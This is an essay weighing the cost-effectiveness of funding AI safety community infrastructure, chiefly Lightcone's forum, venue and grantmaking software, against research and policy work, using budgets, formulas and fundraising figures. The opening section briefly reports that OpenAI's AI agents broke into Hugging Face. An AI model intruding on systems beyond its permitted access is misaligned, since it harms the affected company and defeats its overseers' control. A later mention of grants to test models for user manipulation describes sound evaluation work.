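# Is Community Infrastructure a Cost-Effective Use of AI Safety Funding?

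## What community infrastructure is and the choice a donor faces

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, and donations fund much of it. The mid-2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who gives money in the field, estimates that the largest funder gave about $400 million in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. Donations pay researchers and people who try to change government policy. They also pay for things that both groups use, such as discussion websites, a conference venue, and software for handing out grants.

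A donor has to choose among these. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, told donors in December 2025 that it needed about $2 million to keep a forum, a venue and several smaller projects going for another year. The same money could go to a research group such as Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The money could also go to a think tank such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, which has briefed policymakers on the supply chain for computer chips.

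Redwood and the think tank do direct work, meaning AI safety research or work to change AI policy. Community infrastructure is the forums, venues, software and similar services that many people in a field use. These services do no research or policy work themselves, so they can do good only through the people who use them. A donor therefore has to ask how much the services improve those people's work, and whether that improvement is worth more than the work of another researcher or policy analyst.

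### Forums, venues and software

LessWrong is the forum that matters most here. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, founded it in 2009, and it later fell into neglect. Oliver Habryka, who now heads Lightcone, rebuilt its software in 2017. By then, activity had fallen to about a quarter of its peak, according to his funding application on Manifund, a website where projects publicly request grants. In 2018 his team added the AI Alignment Forum, a part of LessWrong reserved for research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

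The Alignment Forum was meant to make AI alignment easier to learn from public writing. In 2017, newcomers learned the subject mainly by talking to a handful of researchers, because the public writing was so poor that working through it took 200 hours or more, if it was possible at all. By 2020, many people could get started by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best posts. Both figures are Habryka's own estimates, from Lightcone Infrastructure's late-2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

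A 2018 post on the forum shows how this help reaches a researcher. Alex Zhu, who worked independently, published a long set of questions and answers about the research programme of Paul Christiano, a leading figure in the field. Many of Christiano's colleagues had found the programme hard to follow. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, later said that Zhu's post made the whole programme clear to him for the first time and was a major reason he eventually worked on it. The forum's staff provided the site where Hubinger could find the post, but they didn't write it or the research that followed.

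Lighthaven is a venue with a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley. Lightcone bought the property, a hotel, for $16.5 million and spent roughly $6 million renovating it. Its small seating areas hold at most about eight people each, so that crowds break up into conversations. Outside organisations ran almost all of the events there in 2025, and they pay for the space. Donors to a venue like this have to cover only its net cost, which is its spending minus what users pay.

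The software example is the S-Process, a grantmaking method in which evaluators state how the value of each additional dollar to a project falls as the project receives more. A program then uses those statements to calculate how much each project should get. In 2026, Lightcone opened Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses the same technology, to a wider set of funders. The technology had already been used to distribute more than $100 million.

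Field-building is work intended to bring more or better-prepared people into a field, usually through courses and fellowships. It overlaps with community infrastructure but is distinct from it. Lightcone has done some field-building. In December 2021 it invited about 60 students to Berkeley for two weeks to learn about AI alignment and meet people working on the problem, and it founded a machine-learning bootcamp with Redwood. Course organisers can write to their participants two years later and ask what they are doing, which is harder for a forum because its readers come and go, many of them without an account.

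Community infrastructure often houses field-building programmes. Lighthaven, for example, has hosted three cohorts of MATS, which rents rooms there to train new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors. A donor who credits both the programme and the venue with a graduate's whole career counts that career twice.

### Benefit per dollar

Cost-effectiveness is the benefit produced per dollar spent. Suppose a forum costs $1 million a year and saves the researchers who use it 10,000 hours of work a year, compared with having nowhere to share what they know. The forum then seems to save 10 hours of work per $1,000.

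But if the forum closed, researchers would find other ways to communicate. Suppose they would start a mailing list that saved them 6,000 hours. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the project, and the project's impact is the difference between that and what happens with it. Here the difference is 4,000 hours saved, or 4 hours per $1,000.

Four hours per $1,000 is still the average return over the whole budget. A donor with $100,000 needs to know the marginal return, the benefit from the next dollar. If the forum already has its $1 million, it might spend the gift on a better search function that saves another 200 hours, or 2 hours per $1,000. If the forum is $100,000 short and will close without the money, the same gift preserves all 4,000 hours, or 40 hours per $1,000.

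Suppose the donor could instead fund a research assistant whose $100,000 salary frees 500 hours of senior researchers' time, or 5 hours per $1,000. The donor should choose the assistant over the search function, but should choose keeping the forum running over the assistant, even though the forum's past achievements are the same in both comparisons.

The donation's value also depends on what other donors would have done without it. If another donor would have covered the forum's shortfall anyway, the donation freed $100,000 for that donor to spend elsewhere, and its value depends on what that money funded.

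The gap between average and marginal return matters for existing forums. Eli Rose evaluated Lightcone as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, then one of its main funders, and judged that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for the field. Rose also thought it plausible that extra money for LessWrong achieves much less than the first money did, since users write most of the content. Rose guessed that LessWrong's returns fall off perhaps three to ten times more steeply than those of many other grantees. Rose called this figure "very made-up", so it should carry little weight. The reasoning is more persuasive, because a site with volunteer writers could keep much of its value on a smaller budget.

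### Lightcone and its funders

Lightcone is a good main case because it runs a forum, a venue and grantmaking software, and because it has published its income, its spending and its own estimates of its impact. Its 2025 appeal also reprints a recommendation against donating, in which Mikhail Samin argues that LessWrong costs far less to run than Lightcone spends. The impact estimates are limited evidence, because Habryka produced them while asking for money and describes them as "terrible quantitative estimates" that leave out most of what matters. Outside judges are rarely fully independent either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI who ranks Lightcone as the best place to give, discloses a seat on the board of its former parent organisation and long relationships with everyone involved.

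The largest funder in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Lightcone, totalling $2.96 million over two years. $2.59 million supported LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant", a final payment to a grantee whose funding is ending, and covered the rest of Lightcone's work. This division suggests that the funder saw more reason to pay for the forum than for the other programmes, which is a reason for donors to judge them separately.

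In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It did not name them, but Lightcone Infrastructure reported later that year that Good Ventures would accept no further recommendations to fund it. Good Ventures wrote that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work" and attributed it to its leaders' limited time and attention. If that was the reason, a donor can infer little about cost-effectiveness from the withdrawal. Moskovitz has since tentatively agreed to distribute about $5 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform whose users choose which projects to fund.

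The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round. It still funds Lightcone, though Lightcone says about half of SFF's evaluators have historically had to abstain from recommending money for it, largely because they are friends with its staff. The Long-Term Future Fund gives about $3 million a year, mostly in grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Habryka helps manage that fund, so Lightcone had never applied to it as of late 2024.

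That leaves private donors. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023. Others have given a few thousand dollars, some of them explicitly as a fair contribution for their use of the site. Private donors can fund infrastructure, while several newer grant programmes for AI safety, including one at the British research agency ARIA, can pay for research but not for the infrastructure around it, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. Habryka treats the absence of large funders as a strong argument for giving. Their absence makes a private donation less likely to replace someone else's, which matters a good deal, but it does not show that the work is worth the money.

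### Why the benefit is hard to measure

Infrastructure helps many people a little, and nobody records the help. LessWrong had about 4.2 million unique users in 2025, most of whom presumably did nothing for AI safety as a result. Lightcone expects a large part of the site's impact to come from very few people in important positions who learned one crucial thing there, such as a researcher at an AI company who picked up a missing piece of a safety method. If that is right, a typical user's experience is a poor guide to the site's total impact, and a survey of a few hundred readers could miss all of these people.

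Even when a result can be traced to its causes, an evaluator still has to divide the credit among them. Hubinger's move into Christiano's research programme depended on Christiano's ideas, Zhu's explanation and a forum that both Zhu and Hubinger used. There is no settled rule for setting each contributor's credit share, the fraction of a joint result that an evaluator assigns to that contributor. If each contributor is credited with everything that would not have happened without it, the total can be several times the actual benefit.

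The results also come late. Habryka estimates that people usually take three or four years to go from first reading LessWrong to contributing ideas, with a lot of in-person conversation along the way. Lighthaven exists partly to host those conversations. In late 2024, Habryka expected it would take another two to three years to know whether the venue had improved the research and writing that people publish. The venue may close before a donor who waits gets that answer, but a donor who gives now has to rely on the record of earlier years, when the field was smaller and had fewer other places to meet.

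Evaluators must also decide what to count. A charity that hands out malaria nets can estimate deaths averted, and evaluators can use the same measure for other health charities. AI safety has no equivalent, so evaluators use whatever they can observe, such as how often researchers name a forum as an influence on their careers or how many hours people spend reading. For a venue, they can ask users about willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still choose it over the next best option. Subtracting the price paid gives the surplus, the extra value the user gets. Another approach converts everything into quality-adjusted research years, each equal to one year of work by a standard researcher on a standard topic.

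Converting between these measures requires further judgement. An event organiser may be willing to pay $50,000 for a weekend at Lighthaven, but the weekend is worth something to AI safety only if the event is useful to the field. An hour of reading may change a career or have no lasting effect. A large number on any of these scales also doesn't show that the effect was good. Lightcone helped build the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of very powerful AI, and Habryka reported more than 9 million views for it. He guessed that the attention had done good, but warned that this was "certainly not obvious".

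## State the rival claims: infrastructure, research or policy

People who favour infrastructure argue that a small improvement in everyone's work is worth more than a few extra workers. Critics answer that the improvement is too small, or that most of it goes to work of little value. Much of this disagreement is about quantities, and writing the case for infrastructure as a formula shows which ones it depends on.

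### The multiplier argument

Zvi Mowshowitz, recommending Lightcone, wrote of "a large force multiplier" there, and added that several other groups on the same list had one too. To make the idea exact, let R be the money that the field spends on direct work in a year, A the productivity of that money, and Y the field's output:

Y = A × R^α

The exponent α (alpha) determines how much output grows as funding grows. If α is 1, doubling the money doubles the output, but if α is 0.5, it raises output by only 41%. Economists use functions of this form to describe factories and whole economies.

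Spending C dollars on research raises R to R + C, which multiplies output by (1 + C/R)^α. When C is small compared with R, output rises by a fraction of about αC/R. Spending C dollars on infrastructure raises A and leaves R unchanged, so output rises by the same fraction as A. Infrastructure is therefore the better use of the money only if C dollars raise A by a fraction larger than αC/R.

In a hypothetical field that spends $200 million a year, a gift of $2 million, roughly what Lightcone asked for, is 1% of R. Spent on research, it raises output by 0.5% if α is 0.5, and by 1% if α is 1. Infrastructure has to raise output by more than that to be the better use of the gift. None of these inputs is a measurement, and $200 million is now far too low for actual AI safety spending.

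Adding up the funders in the November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* gives about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. The thresholds for a $2 million gift fall accordingly:

| Yearly spending on direct work (R) | Threshold if α = 0.5 | Threshold if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million (invented) | 0.5% | 1% |
| $566 million (2025) | 0.18% | 0.35% |
| $1.85 billion (expected for 2026) | 0.05% | 0.11% |

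Both totals are rough. They count some money twice, because Coefficient Giving funds organisations that also make grants, and they include money for field-building and infrastructure. If a third of the 2026 total is duplicate or isn't direct work, the thresholds rise to about 0.08% and 0.16%. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and including that would lower the thresholds.

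Either way, the percentages are tiny. If a year of research costs $200,000, then $2 million hires ten researchers and $1.85 billion pays for about 9,250. When α is 1, a $2 million service does as much good as the ten new hires if it saves each of the 9,250 researchers a little over two hours a year.

This makes the multiplier argument persuasive, but it is also a reason to distrust the argument. Nobody could detect a gain or loss of two hours a year in a researcher's output, and a busy forum can easily waste that much of a reader's time. On paper, almost any service that reaches the whole field passes the test, including many that no sensible donor would pay for.

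Few services reach the whole field, so the rise in A is the share of the field's work a service affects, multiplied by the improvement in that share. If LessWrong affects a tenth of the work and makes it 1% better, A rises by 0.1%. At 2026 spending levels, that rise is better than what research would achieve if α is 0.5, and slightly worse if α is 1.

Infrastructure can become a better buy as the field grows. A forum post costs no more to host when ten times as many researchers read it, although a venue has a fixed number of rooms. But a growing field also has more places to talk. One donor who gave Lightcone $10,000 out of gratitude for LessWrong expected the site to matter less in future, because people now discuss advanced AI in many other places. If LessWrong's share of the field's work shrinks as fast as R grows, the lower threshold doesn't make the site more cost-effective to fund.

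### The case for policy

Michael Dickens, who reviews organisations in some detail before donating, rejects the formula's assumption that all direct work is equally valuable per dollar. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* asks the reader to imagine ten categories of AI safety work, each worth one point. If Lightcone Infrastructure makes every category 20% better, a donation to it is worth two points. Well-directed policy work is worth five, so Lightcone is twice as good as average AI safety work but less than half as good as the best policy work. Dickens says he made the numbers up, and Lightcone reprints the passage in its own appeal.

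In the model, a donation to average work adds one point, and a whole category of work is also worth one point. This scoring implicitly assumes that each category is about as big as the donation, and that the whole field is only ten times as big. In 2026 the field is about 925 times the size of a $2 million donation. If each $2 million of the field is worth one point, a service that makes the whole field 0.54% better is worth five points, the same as Dickens's favoured policy work.

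So a donor can accept that good policy work is five times as valuable as average work and still prefer infrastructure, provided that $2 million of infrastructure improves the field by more than about half a percent. A 20% improvement across a $1.85 billion field would equal $370 million of average research, and hardly anyone thinks a $2 million gift buys that. If the 20% figure is right at all, it describes Lightcone's entire contribution, and one more donation buys part of that. How large a part depends on whether the money keeps the organisation open or pays for extras.

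Other changes reverse the result even in Dickens's small field. Infrastructure scores higher if it makes each category more than 50% better, or if policy is worth less than two points. It is also more cost-effective if the five points of policy work cost more than two and a half times as much as the two points from Lightcone, but Dickens gives no costs. Counting policy as one of the ten categories, so that Lightcone improves it too, raises Lightcone's score only to 2.8, still below policy's five.

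The five points also depend on the money being "well-directed". Dickens spent an hour or two on each organisation he reviewed, and he disliked many of those working on policy. He found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's research mostly tangential or unrelated to the risk of human extinction, although Open Philanthropy had given the center $105 million. He thought it slightly more likely than not that the world would be better off without the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government offices and think tanks. By his own account, then, a donor who gives to "AI policy" without choosing carefully should not expect five points. People who have studied the question also disagree about which organisations to choose. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommended seven, including the three Dickens liked least.

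Dickens has since looked at the field more widely in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities that covered 77 organisations. He concluded that too few people work on getting policies adopted, as opposed to studying them. But in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* he expects neither a pause in AI development nor milder regulation to work, and he doesn't expect alignment researchers to prevent extinction either. He is comparing long shots when he favours policy, so a small change in the odds of one of them could turn a factor of five into a factor of two.

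### Whose work gets multiplied

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, gave Lightcone $100,000 and then decided not to give again the next year. *My 2025 donations (so far)* (Ngo, 2025) lists the gift first among about $460,000 of donations and gives his reasons for them. His explanation for stopping, posted under Lightcone's appeal, is unusual because he accepts the multiplier claim. He told Habryka that Lightcone was multiplying other people's efforts "to a pretty insane degree", but that he could think of very few people whose efforts he wanted to multiply. He would rather one or two staff kept LessWrong going while the others did research or built something new. A member of the team replied that LessWrong often has only one or two core people on it already.

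In the comments on *My 2025 donations (so far)*, Ngo explains that he has come to think a few people produce most of the value, and that they can do so repeatedly because of skill rather than luck. He is no longer interested in drawing in large numbers of people and hoping for good results.

That belief doesn't by itself count against infrastructure. Imagine 1,000 researchers, ten of whom produce 90% of the value. A forum that makes all of them 1% more productive raises the total by 1%, exactly as it would if they were all equally good. The skew matters if the best ten don't use the forum. In that case a 1% improvement in the other 990 raises the total by only 0.1%. (If some of the 990 are doing harm, helping them makes matters worse, which is a separate worry.)

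Ngo's position is easier to defend as a claim about R, because the case for paying people directly gets stronger as the number a donor thinks worth helping falls. Suppose a donor cares only about those ten people, who together spend $20 million a year. A gift of $2 million increases their money by 10%. To do better, $2 million of infrastructure would have to make them about 5% more productive if α is 0.5, or 10% if α is 1. That is more than ninety times the threshold for the field as a whole.

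Few donors can copy Ngo. He describes his views as idiosyncratic and says he has spent a lot of time developing them. He now wants to "bet on" his own taste in research, and his next step is to hire assistants for himself. A donor without that background may mistake the ten most famous researchers for the ten best.

The objection also doesn't apply equally to every kind of infrastructure. Unlike a forum, which helps anyone who turns up, grantmaking software lets evaluators be as selective as they like. By November 2026, Ngo was one of fifteen confirmed evaluators for the grantmaking platform Lightcone Commons, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

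### The donor who can't tell which work is best

Dickens himself replies to the policy objection. He writes that he might give to Lightcone if he were very unsure what sort of work was best, because it helps a little with many things. Habryka's funding application on Manifund had already persuaded him that Lightcone could compete with the best charities, and he gave $200 to reward the write-up.

His model can be extended to a donor who doesn't know which of ten categories is best. If nine are worth one point each and the tenth is worth five, a blind pick is worth 1.4 points on average, while infrastructure that improves all ten by 20% is worth 2.8. The donor should therefore choose infrastructure unless the chance of picking the best category is above 45%.

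The reply depends heavily on the 20% improvement. At 10%, infrastructure is worth 1.4 points and only ties with the blind pick. At 5% it is worth 0.7, and a donor who knows nothing would do better to pick a category at random. Spreading help widely has no value of its own to a donor who wants to do the most good on average. Uncertainty makes infrastructure look better only because it lowers the value of the alternative from five points to 1.4.

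An unsure donor can also let a specialist decide. Dickens wanted to do this for AI policy but couldn't find a grantmaker whose judgement he shared, so he reviewed the organisations himself.

### Is infrastructure neglected?

Money usually does more good where other donors give less, so Lightcone's complaint that new grant programmes exclude infrastructure is also an argument for funding infrastructure.

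Recent research grants fit the complaint. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the Alignment Project with money from several governments, companies and foundations, including ARIA, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its first 60 awards went to research in fields from learning theory to economics. Lightcone says that AI companies' own grant programmes are also limited to research. The AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and several philanthropists set up, is similarly narrow. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 research projects share more than $5 million, and the remaining money is reserved for "narrowly-scoped research projects".

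Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, pays for infrastructure. Its open call for capacity-building covers events, coworking spaces and online infrastructure. It gave $50 million for two years to Kairos, an organisation that began by supporting university groups, and $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that is now building a campus for more than 200 people in San Francisco. These grants show that large sums don't go only to researchers, but most of the money is for field-building, so it isn't proof that shared services are well funded.

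Smaller funders pay for shared services too. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $301,600 grant to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs coordination groups for about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. Future Matters took over two of those groups from other organisations that couldn't keep running them alone.

Lightcone has a good argument that its funding is unusually restricted. Habryka believes Coefficient Giving still has "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to it. A donor can reasonably treat this as a reason to give to Lightcone, but not as a reason to give to another forum or venue that Coefficient Giving is willing to fund.

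### How much money research already has

Research money has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million. It is also looking for people to start new AI safety organisations, and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing for AI safety in 2025, may give $250 million in 2026. Individual research groups have benefited too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports the commitments to one nonprofit for 2025.

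More funding is coming, and Coefficient Giving is recruiting staff to help distribute it. Its recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. Too few people can find and check the projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Because the post is a job advertisement, the funder has reason to stress the shortage, but its own spending figures make the claim believable.

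If checking projects is the bottleneck, an extra dollar for research does less than it used to, so α in the formula is lower, and so is the threshold that infrastructure has to beat. A shortage of checking capacity is also an argument for grantmaking software in particular. Habryka estimates that the S-Process made the grants it handled at least 20% to 30% more cost-effective, and perhaps doubled their value, but this is his judgement, with no comparison group. Even a 5% improvement would add the equivalent of more than $2 million to the roughly $45 million that Lightcone Commons expects to move in its first round. But the platform charges funders a 5% fee, 3% for itself and 2% for evaluators, so it may be able to cover its costs without donations.

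Small research projects can still go unfunded. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its 60 awards. A 2026 funding round by grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, drew 581 applications, and its reviewers endorsed 91 of them. The round had $1 million and funded 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. Some will have found money elsewhere. A donor who can judge such projects, or who trusts the reviewers, could fund several of them at the average award of about $30,000. A funder that needs to grant $30 million per employee is unlikely to fund them first.

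### How much money policy work has

The essay *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that private donors are most needed in political work, because companies can ignore safety research unless the law makes them use it. Under US tax law, an ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), may do only a limited amount of lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction, and most foundations can't easily fund it. The AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025. The essay compares this with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the largest 501(c)(4) AI safety group.

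The comparison exaggerates the gap. It sets a whole industry's lobbying, much of it unrelated to catastrophic risk, against one organisation's. The essay recommends another advocacy group that started with $20 million from Anthropic. The essay also counts only three policy grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, and a reader pointed to five more of over $1 million each. The author replied that all five went to ordinary charities, which can't lobby freely.

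Dickens, commenting on the essay, thought an organisation's legal form mattered less than the kind of work it did. He said charities that campaign for strict limits on AI are also short of money because most large funders avoid them. This is more convincing than the lobbying totals because it explains why a funding gap would persist despite so much new money. A donor who agrees may still have trouble acting on it, because ControlAI, Dickens's favourite lobbying organisation, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more.

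Some policy gaps are small enough for a single donor to fill. In August 2026, the European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce rules on the most capable models, but it lacked the capacity to test them for some of the risks those rules cover. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research to test whether models manipulate their users. It also gave $100,000 to a British think tank, partly for opinion polling, to help protect the UK's AI Security Institute from losing political support. These were among five grants Founders Pledge made in six months, which came to a little over $1 million, about half of what Lightcone needed for a year.

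American donors can deduct gifts to Lightcone, a 501(c)(3), but not money given for lobbying. By the essay's calculation, someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity gives up about $659,000 after the deduction. The same sacrifice buys only $659,000 of lobbying, so a dollar of lobbying has to do about one and a half times as much good as a dollar of infrastructure to match it. In Dickens's model, this cuts the value of the policy gift from five points to 3.3, which is still more than Lightcone's two.

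## Find out what an extra donation would pay for

The comparisons so far treat $2 million of infrastructure as a single purchase. Most donors give far less and add to a budget that others have already partly funded. What a donation pays for depends on how much the organisation still needs and on what its managers would cut without it or add with it.

### Reading the accounts

Lightcone Infrastructure reports Lighthaven's finances separately from its other work. The venue cost about $3.6 million to run in 2025, including $1 million of mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million. LessWrong and the other projects, which bring in little, needed another $1.7 million. Lightcone also had to pay $1 million of mortgage interest deferred from 2024.

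| 2025 | Spending | Income from users | Net cost to donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven | $3.6 million | $3.2 million | $0.4 million |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million (after any income) | – | $1.7 million |
| Interest owed from 2024 | $1.0 million | – | $1.0 million |
| Total | $6.3 million | $3.2 million | $3.1 million |

Gross cost, meaning everything the organisation spent, was about twice the net cost. The gap is much wider for its venue, Lighthaven, so judging the venue by its $3.6 million of spending would overstate its cost to donors ninefold.

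The late interest payment was a one-off. Without it, donors would have paid $2.1 million, which is why Lightcone asked for about $2 million for 2026. Lightcone will owe the regular $1 million of interest every year that it keeps the property. The roughly $22.5 million spent on buying and renovating the hotel shouldn't affect the decision, because a new donation can't change it.

Property tax is harder to classify. Lighthaven paid around $300,000 in 2025 and has applied for an exemption, a process that takes two or three years. If the application succeeds, Lightcone gets that money back, and the venue's 2025 loss shrinks to about $100,000.

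A cost can also be hard to see in the accounts. In November 2025 Lightcone used Lighthaven for Inkhaven, a residency in which 41 writers each published a blog post every day. Fees and about $75,000 of sponsorship nearly covered the bills. Habryka still puts the net cost at around $50,000, mostly because Lightcone could have rented the rooms to someone else. A donor looking at the accounts would see only slightly lower event income.

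Lighthaven's net cost is also hard to predict, because it is a small difference between two large sums. Habryka expected upkeep of $800,000 and income of $1 million in 2024. Both turned out $800,000 higher, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, so the loss matched his forecast. For 2025 he expected to break even on $2.6 million, but the venue lost $400,000.

The forecast for 2026 is riskier because MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that paid Lighthaven about $1.2 million in 2025, is moving its summer programme to its own space. Habryka still expects the venue's income to rise by $100,000 to $200,000, since most other clients pay more per day. But if other bookings replaced only half of what MATS paid, donors' share of the venue's costs would rise from $400,000 to about $1 million, less whatever Lighthaven saved by hosting fewer people.

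### What $10,000 buys

If Lightcone raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, and had no firm promises of more, Habryka expected to shut it down and start selling Lighthaven. He would find a good home for LessWrong's existing posts, but he didn't expect to keep running the site on a much smaller budget. With $2 million, he said, Lightcone would carry on as before, probably with one more major project and one or two new hires.

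If Lightcone raised just over the lower figure, it would survive by borrowing against a building it owns next to Lighthaven. That would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and perhaps another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income from the venue.

The value of a gift therefore depends on how much Lightcone raises in total. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a year of Lightcone's work is worth as much as $5 million of average research, that each dollar raised above $1.4 million is worth 50 cents of research, and that the money achieves nothing if Lightcone closes. A donor considering a $10,000 gift has a rough range for what everyone else will give in total, and thinks every amount in that range is equally likely.

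| What others give | Chance that $10,000 prevents closure | Expected value, in dollars of research |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million to $0.8 million | 0 | $0 |
| $1.2 million to $1.6 million | 2.5% | $127,500 |
| $2.2 million to $2.6 million | 0 | $5,000 |

In the middle case, the gift makes the difference if the other donations fall short of the line by $10,000 or less. That window is one-fortieth of the $400,000 range, so the chance is 2.5%, and 2.5% of $5 million is $125,000. There is also a 50% chance that Lightcone has already passed the line and the gift buys $5,000 worth of extras, which adds $2,500.

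So the same gift to the same organisation can be worth nothing, half its cost or almost thirteen times its cost. The average return at the survival line is about $3.60 per dollar ($5 million of benefit for $1.4 million of donations), which matches none of these.

The high figure holds only if the donor knows a lot about other people's plans. If the range is $0.4 million to $2.4 million, its midpoint is still $1.4 million, but the chance of preventing closure drops to 0.5% and the gift is worth only $27,500.

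The $1.4 million threshold is also less precise than it looks. Habryka told a commenter that it "really isn't a particularly natural milestone", because reaching it would still mean major cuts. An imprecise threshold doesn't change the arithmetic much. If closure is certain at $1.2 million, impossible at $1.6 million, and steadily less likely in between, each extra $10,000 in that range still lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. But surviving with major cuts is worth less than a normal year, so the $5 million figure should be lower.

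### How much Lightcone raised

In early June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page on the donation site Every.org showed $1,457,155 raised toward a $2 million goal. By late August, eleven weeks later, the total had risen by only $1,200, to $1,458,355. That left the campaign about $58,000 above the survival line and $542,000 below business as usual.

The true total may be higher because Lightcone also accepts direct transfers of cryptocurrency and other assets. Supporters can also give elsewhere, though an older Lightcone appeal on Manifund raised only $82,005 of its $1 million goal. Lightcone doesn't appear to have published a combined total for 2026 or an appeal for 2027.

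The previous campaign had a similar result. Lightcone Infrastructure closed it in January 2025, having raised just over $2.1 million of its $3 million goal. Habryka thought that raising less than $2 million would probably have meant shutting down or making very extensive cuts. In mid-2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the EA Infrastructure Fund, another grantmaker, gave enough for Lightcone to pay its late interest without taking out a loan. Habryka doubts that the EA Infrastructure Fund will give again, because its leadership is changing.

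Two Lightcone campaigns in a row finished about 5% above the amount it needed. Those totals fit two explanations. The last gifts may have been decisive both times, or larger donors may watch the total and give until Lightcone has enough, in which case a small gift mostly saves them money.

Lightcone kept going in 2026, so a donation in December can't affect whether it survives that year. The money would go towards 2027, when the thresholds may be different because, for example, MATS will be paying less rent and Lightcone Commons may be earning fees. Before relying on last year's figures, a donor should ask how much cash Lightcone has, what other people have pledged and what the next $100,000 would pay for. The cash matters because Lightcone had less than a month's spending in the bank when it launched its last appeal.

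A donation's value also depends on when it arrives. When asked whether a supporter should give now or wait a year, Habryka estimated that Lightcone discounts future money by about 15% a year. On that estimate, $10,000 today is as useful to Lightcone as $11,500 a year from now.

### Why the match was 12.5%

SFF offered to add 12.5% to donations of up to $2.6 million, so Lightcone could receive at most $325,000 from the match. Lightcone had applied with a rate of 25% but got half that because of an old debt.

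The cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded Lightcone through its charitable arm before collapsing in 2022. Lightcone later returned around half the money in a settlement with the bankruptcy estate. Jaan Tallinn, whose giving SFF organises, helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on future donations. He expects to pay only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until he has recovered $1.29 million.

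A $10,000 gift therefore brought Lightcone another $1,250 in cash and reduced what it owed by the same amount. Lightcone said that meeting the full target would have brought it very close to receiving SFF's grants in full again.

The match adds at most modestly to the value of a donation, because SFF funds other AI safety projects and might have given the extra $1,250 to one of them. It helps slightly more when funding is close to the minimum needed to stay open. In the example above, the match makes a $10,000 gift effectively $11,250, which raises its chance of preventing closure from 2.5% to 2.8%.

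### Whether more money improves the forum

When an organization has far more money than it needs to survive, a donor has to judge the value of what extra money would pay for. Eli Rose guesses that returns fall three to ten times more steeply at LessWrong than at many other grantees, which is a very wide range. Suppose that doubling a typical grantee's budget makes its next dollar 8% less valuable. Doubling LessWrong's budget would then make its next dollar 24% to 80% less valuable, so that dollar might do about three-quarters as much good as before or only a fifth.

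Besides the site's reliance on volunteer writers, Rose's reasons included doubts about some projects on Lightcone's late-2024 wish list. Lightcone's statements that it had little slack and that its staff were taking large pay cuts made him more favourable, as did his view that careful interface design can improve online discussion and that LessWrong does it well. He still thought people who share Lightcone's goals could reasonably rank it among their best options. Because Good Ventures withdrew, Open Philanthropy never decided how much more to give, and Rose wasn't sure what it would have decided.

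In a comment, one researcher who used LessWrong every day called the site's existing value "immense" but worried that paying for more features might do harm, since the interface was getting busier and readers benefit from fewer distractions. After Habryka replied with details, the researcher compared the site with earlier versions and became more optimistic.

Habryka argues that design determines what people write and read. His example is "quick takes", a format for short posts. They became popular only in 2023, when the team made them prominent enough for readers to notice good ones without making every casual remark feel important. He also points out that most of LessWrong's traffic goes to posts more than a year old. Readers have to find those among roughly 100,000 others, so the tools for finding them matter more than on a news site.

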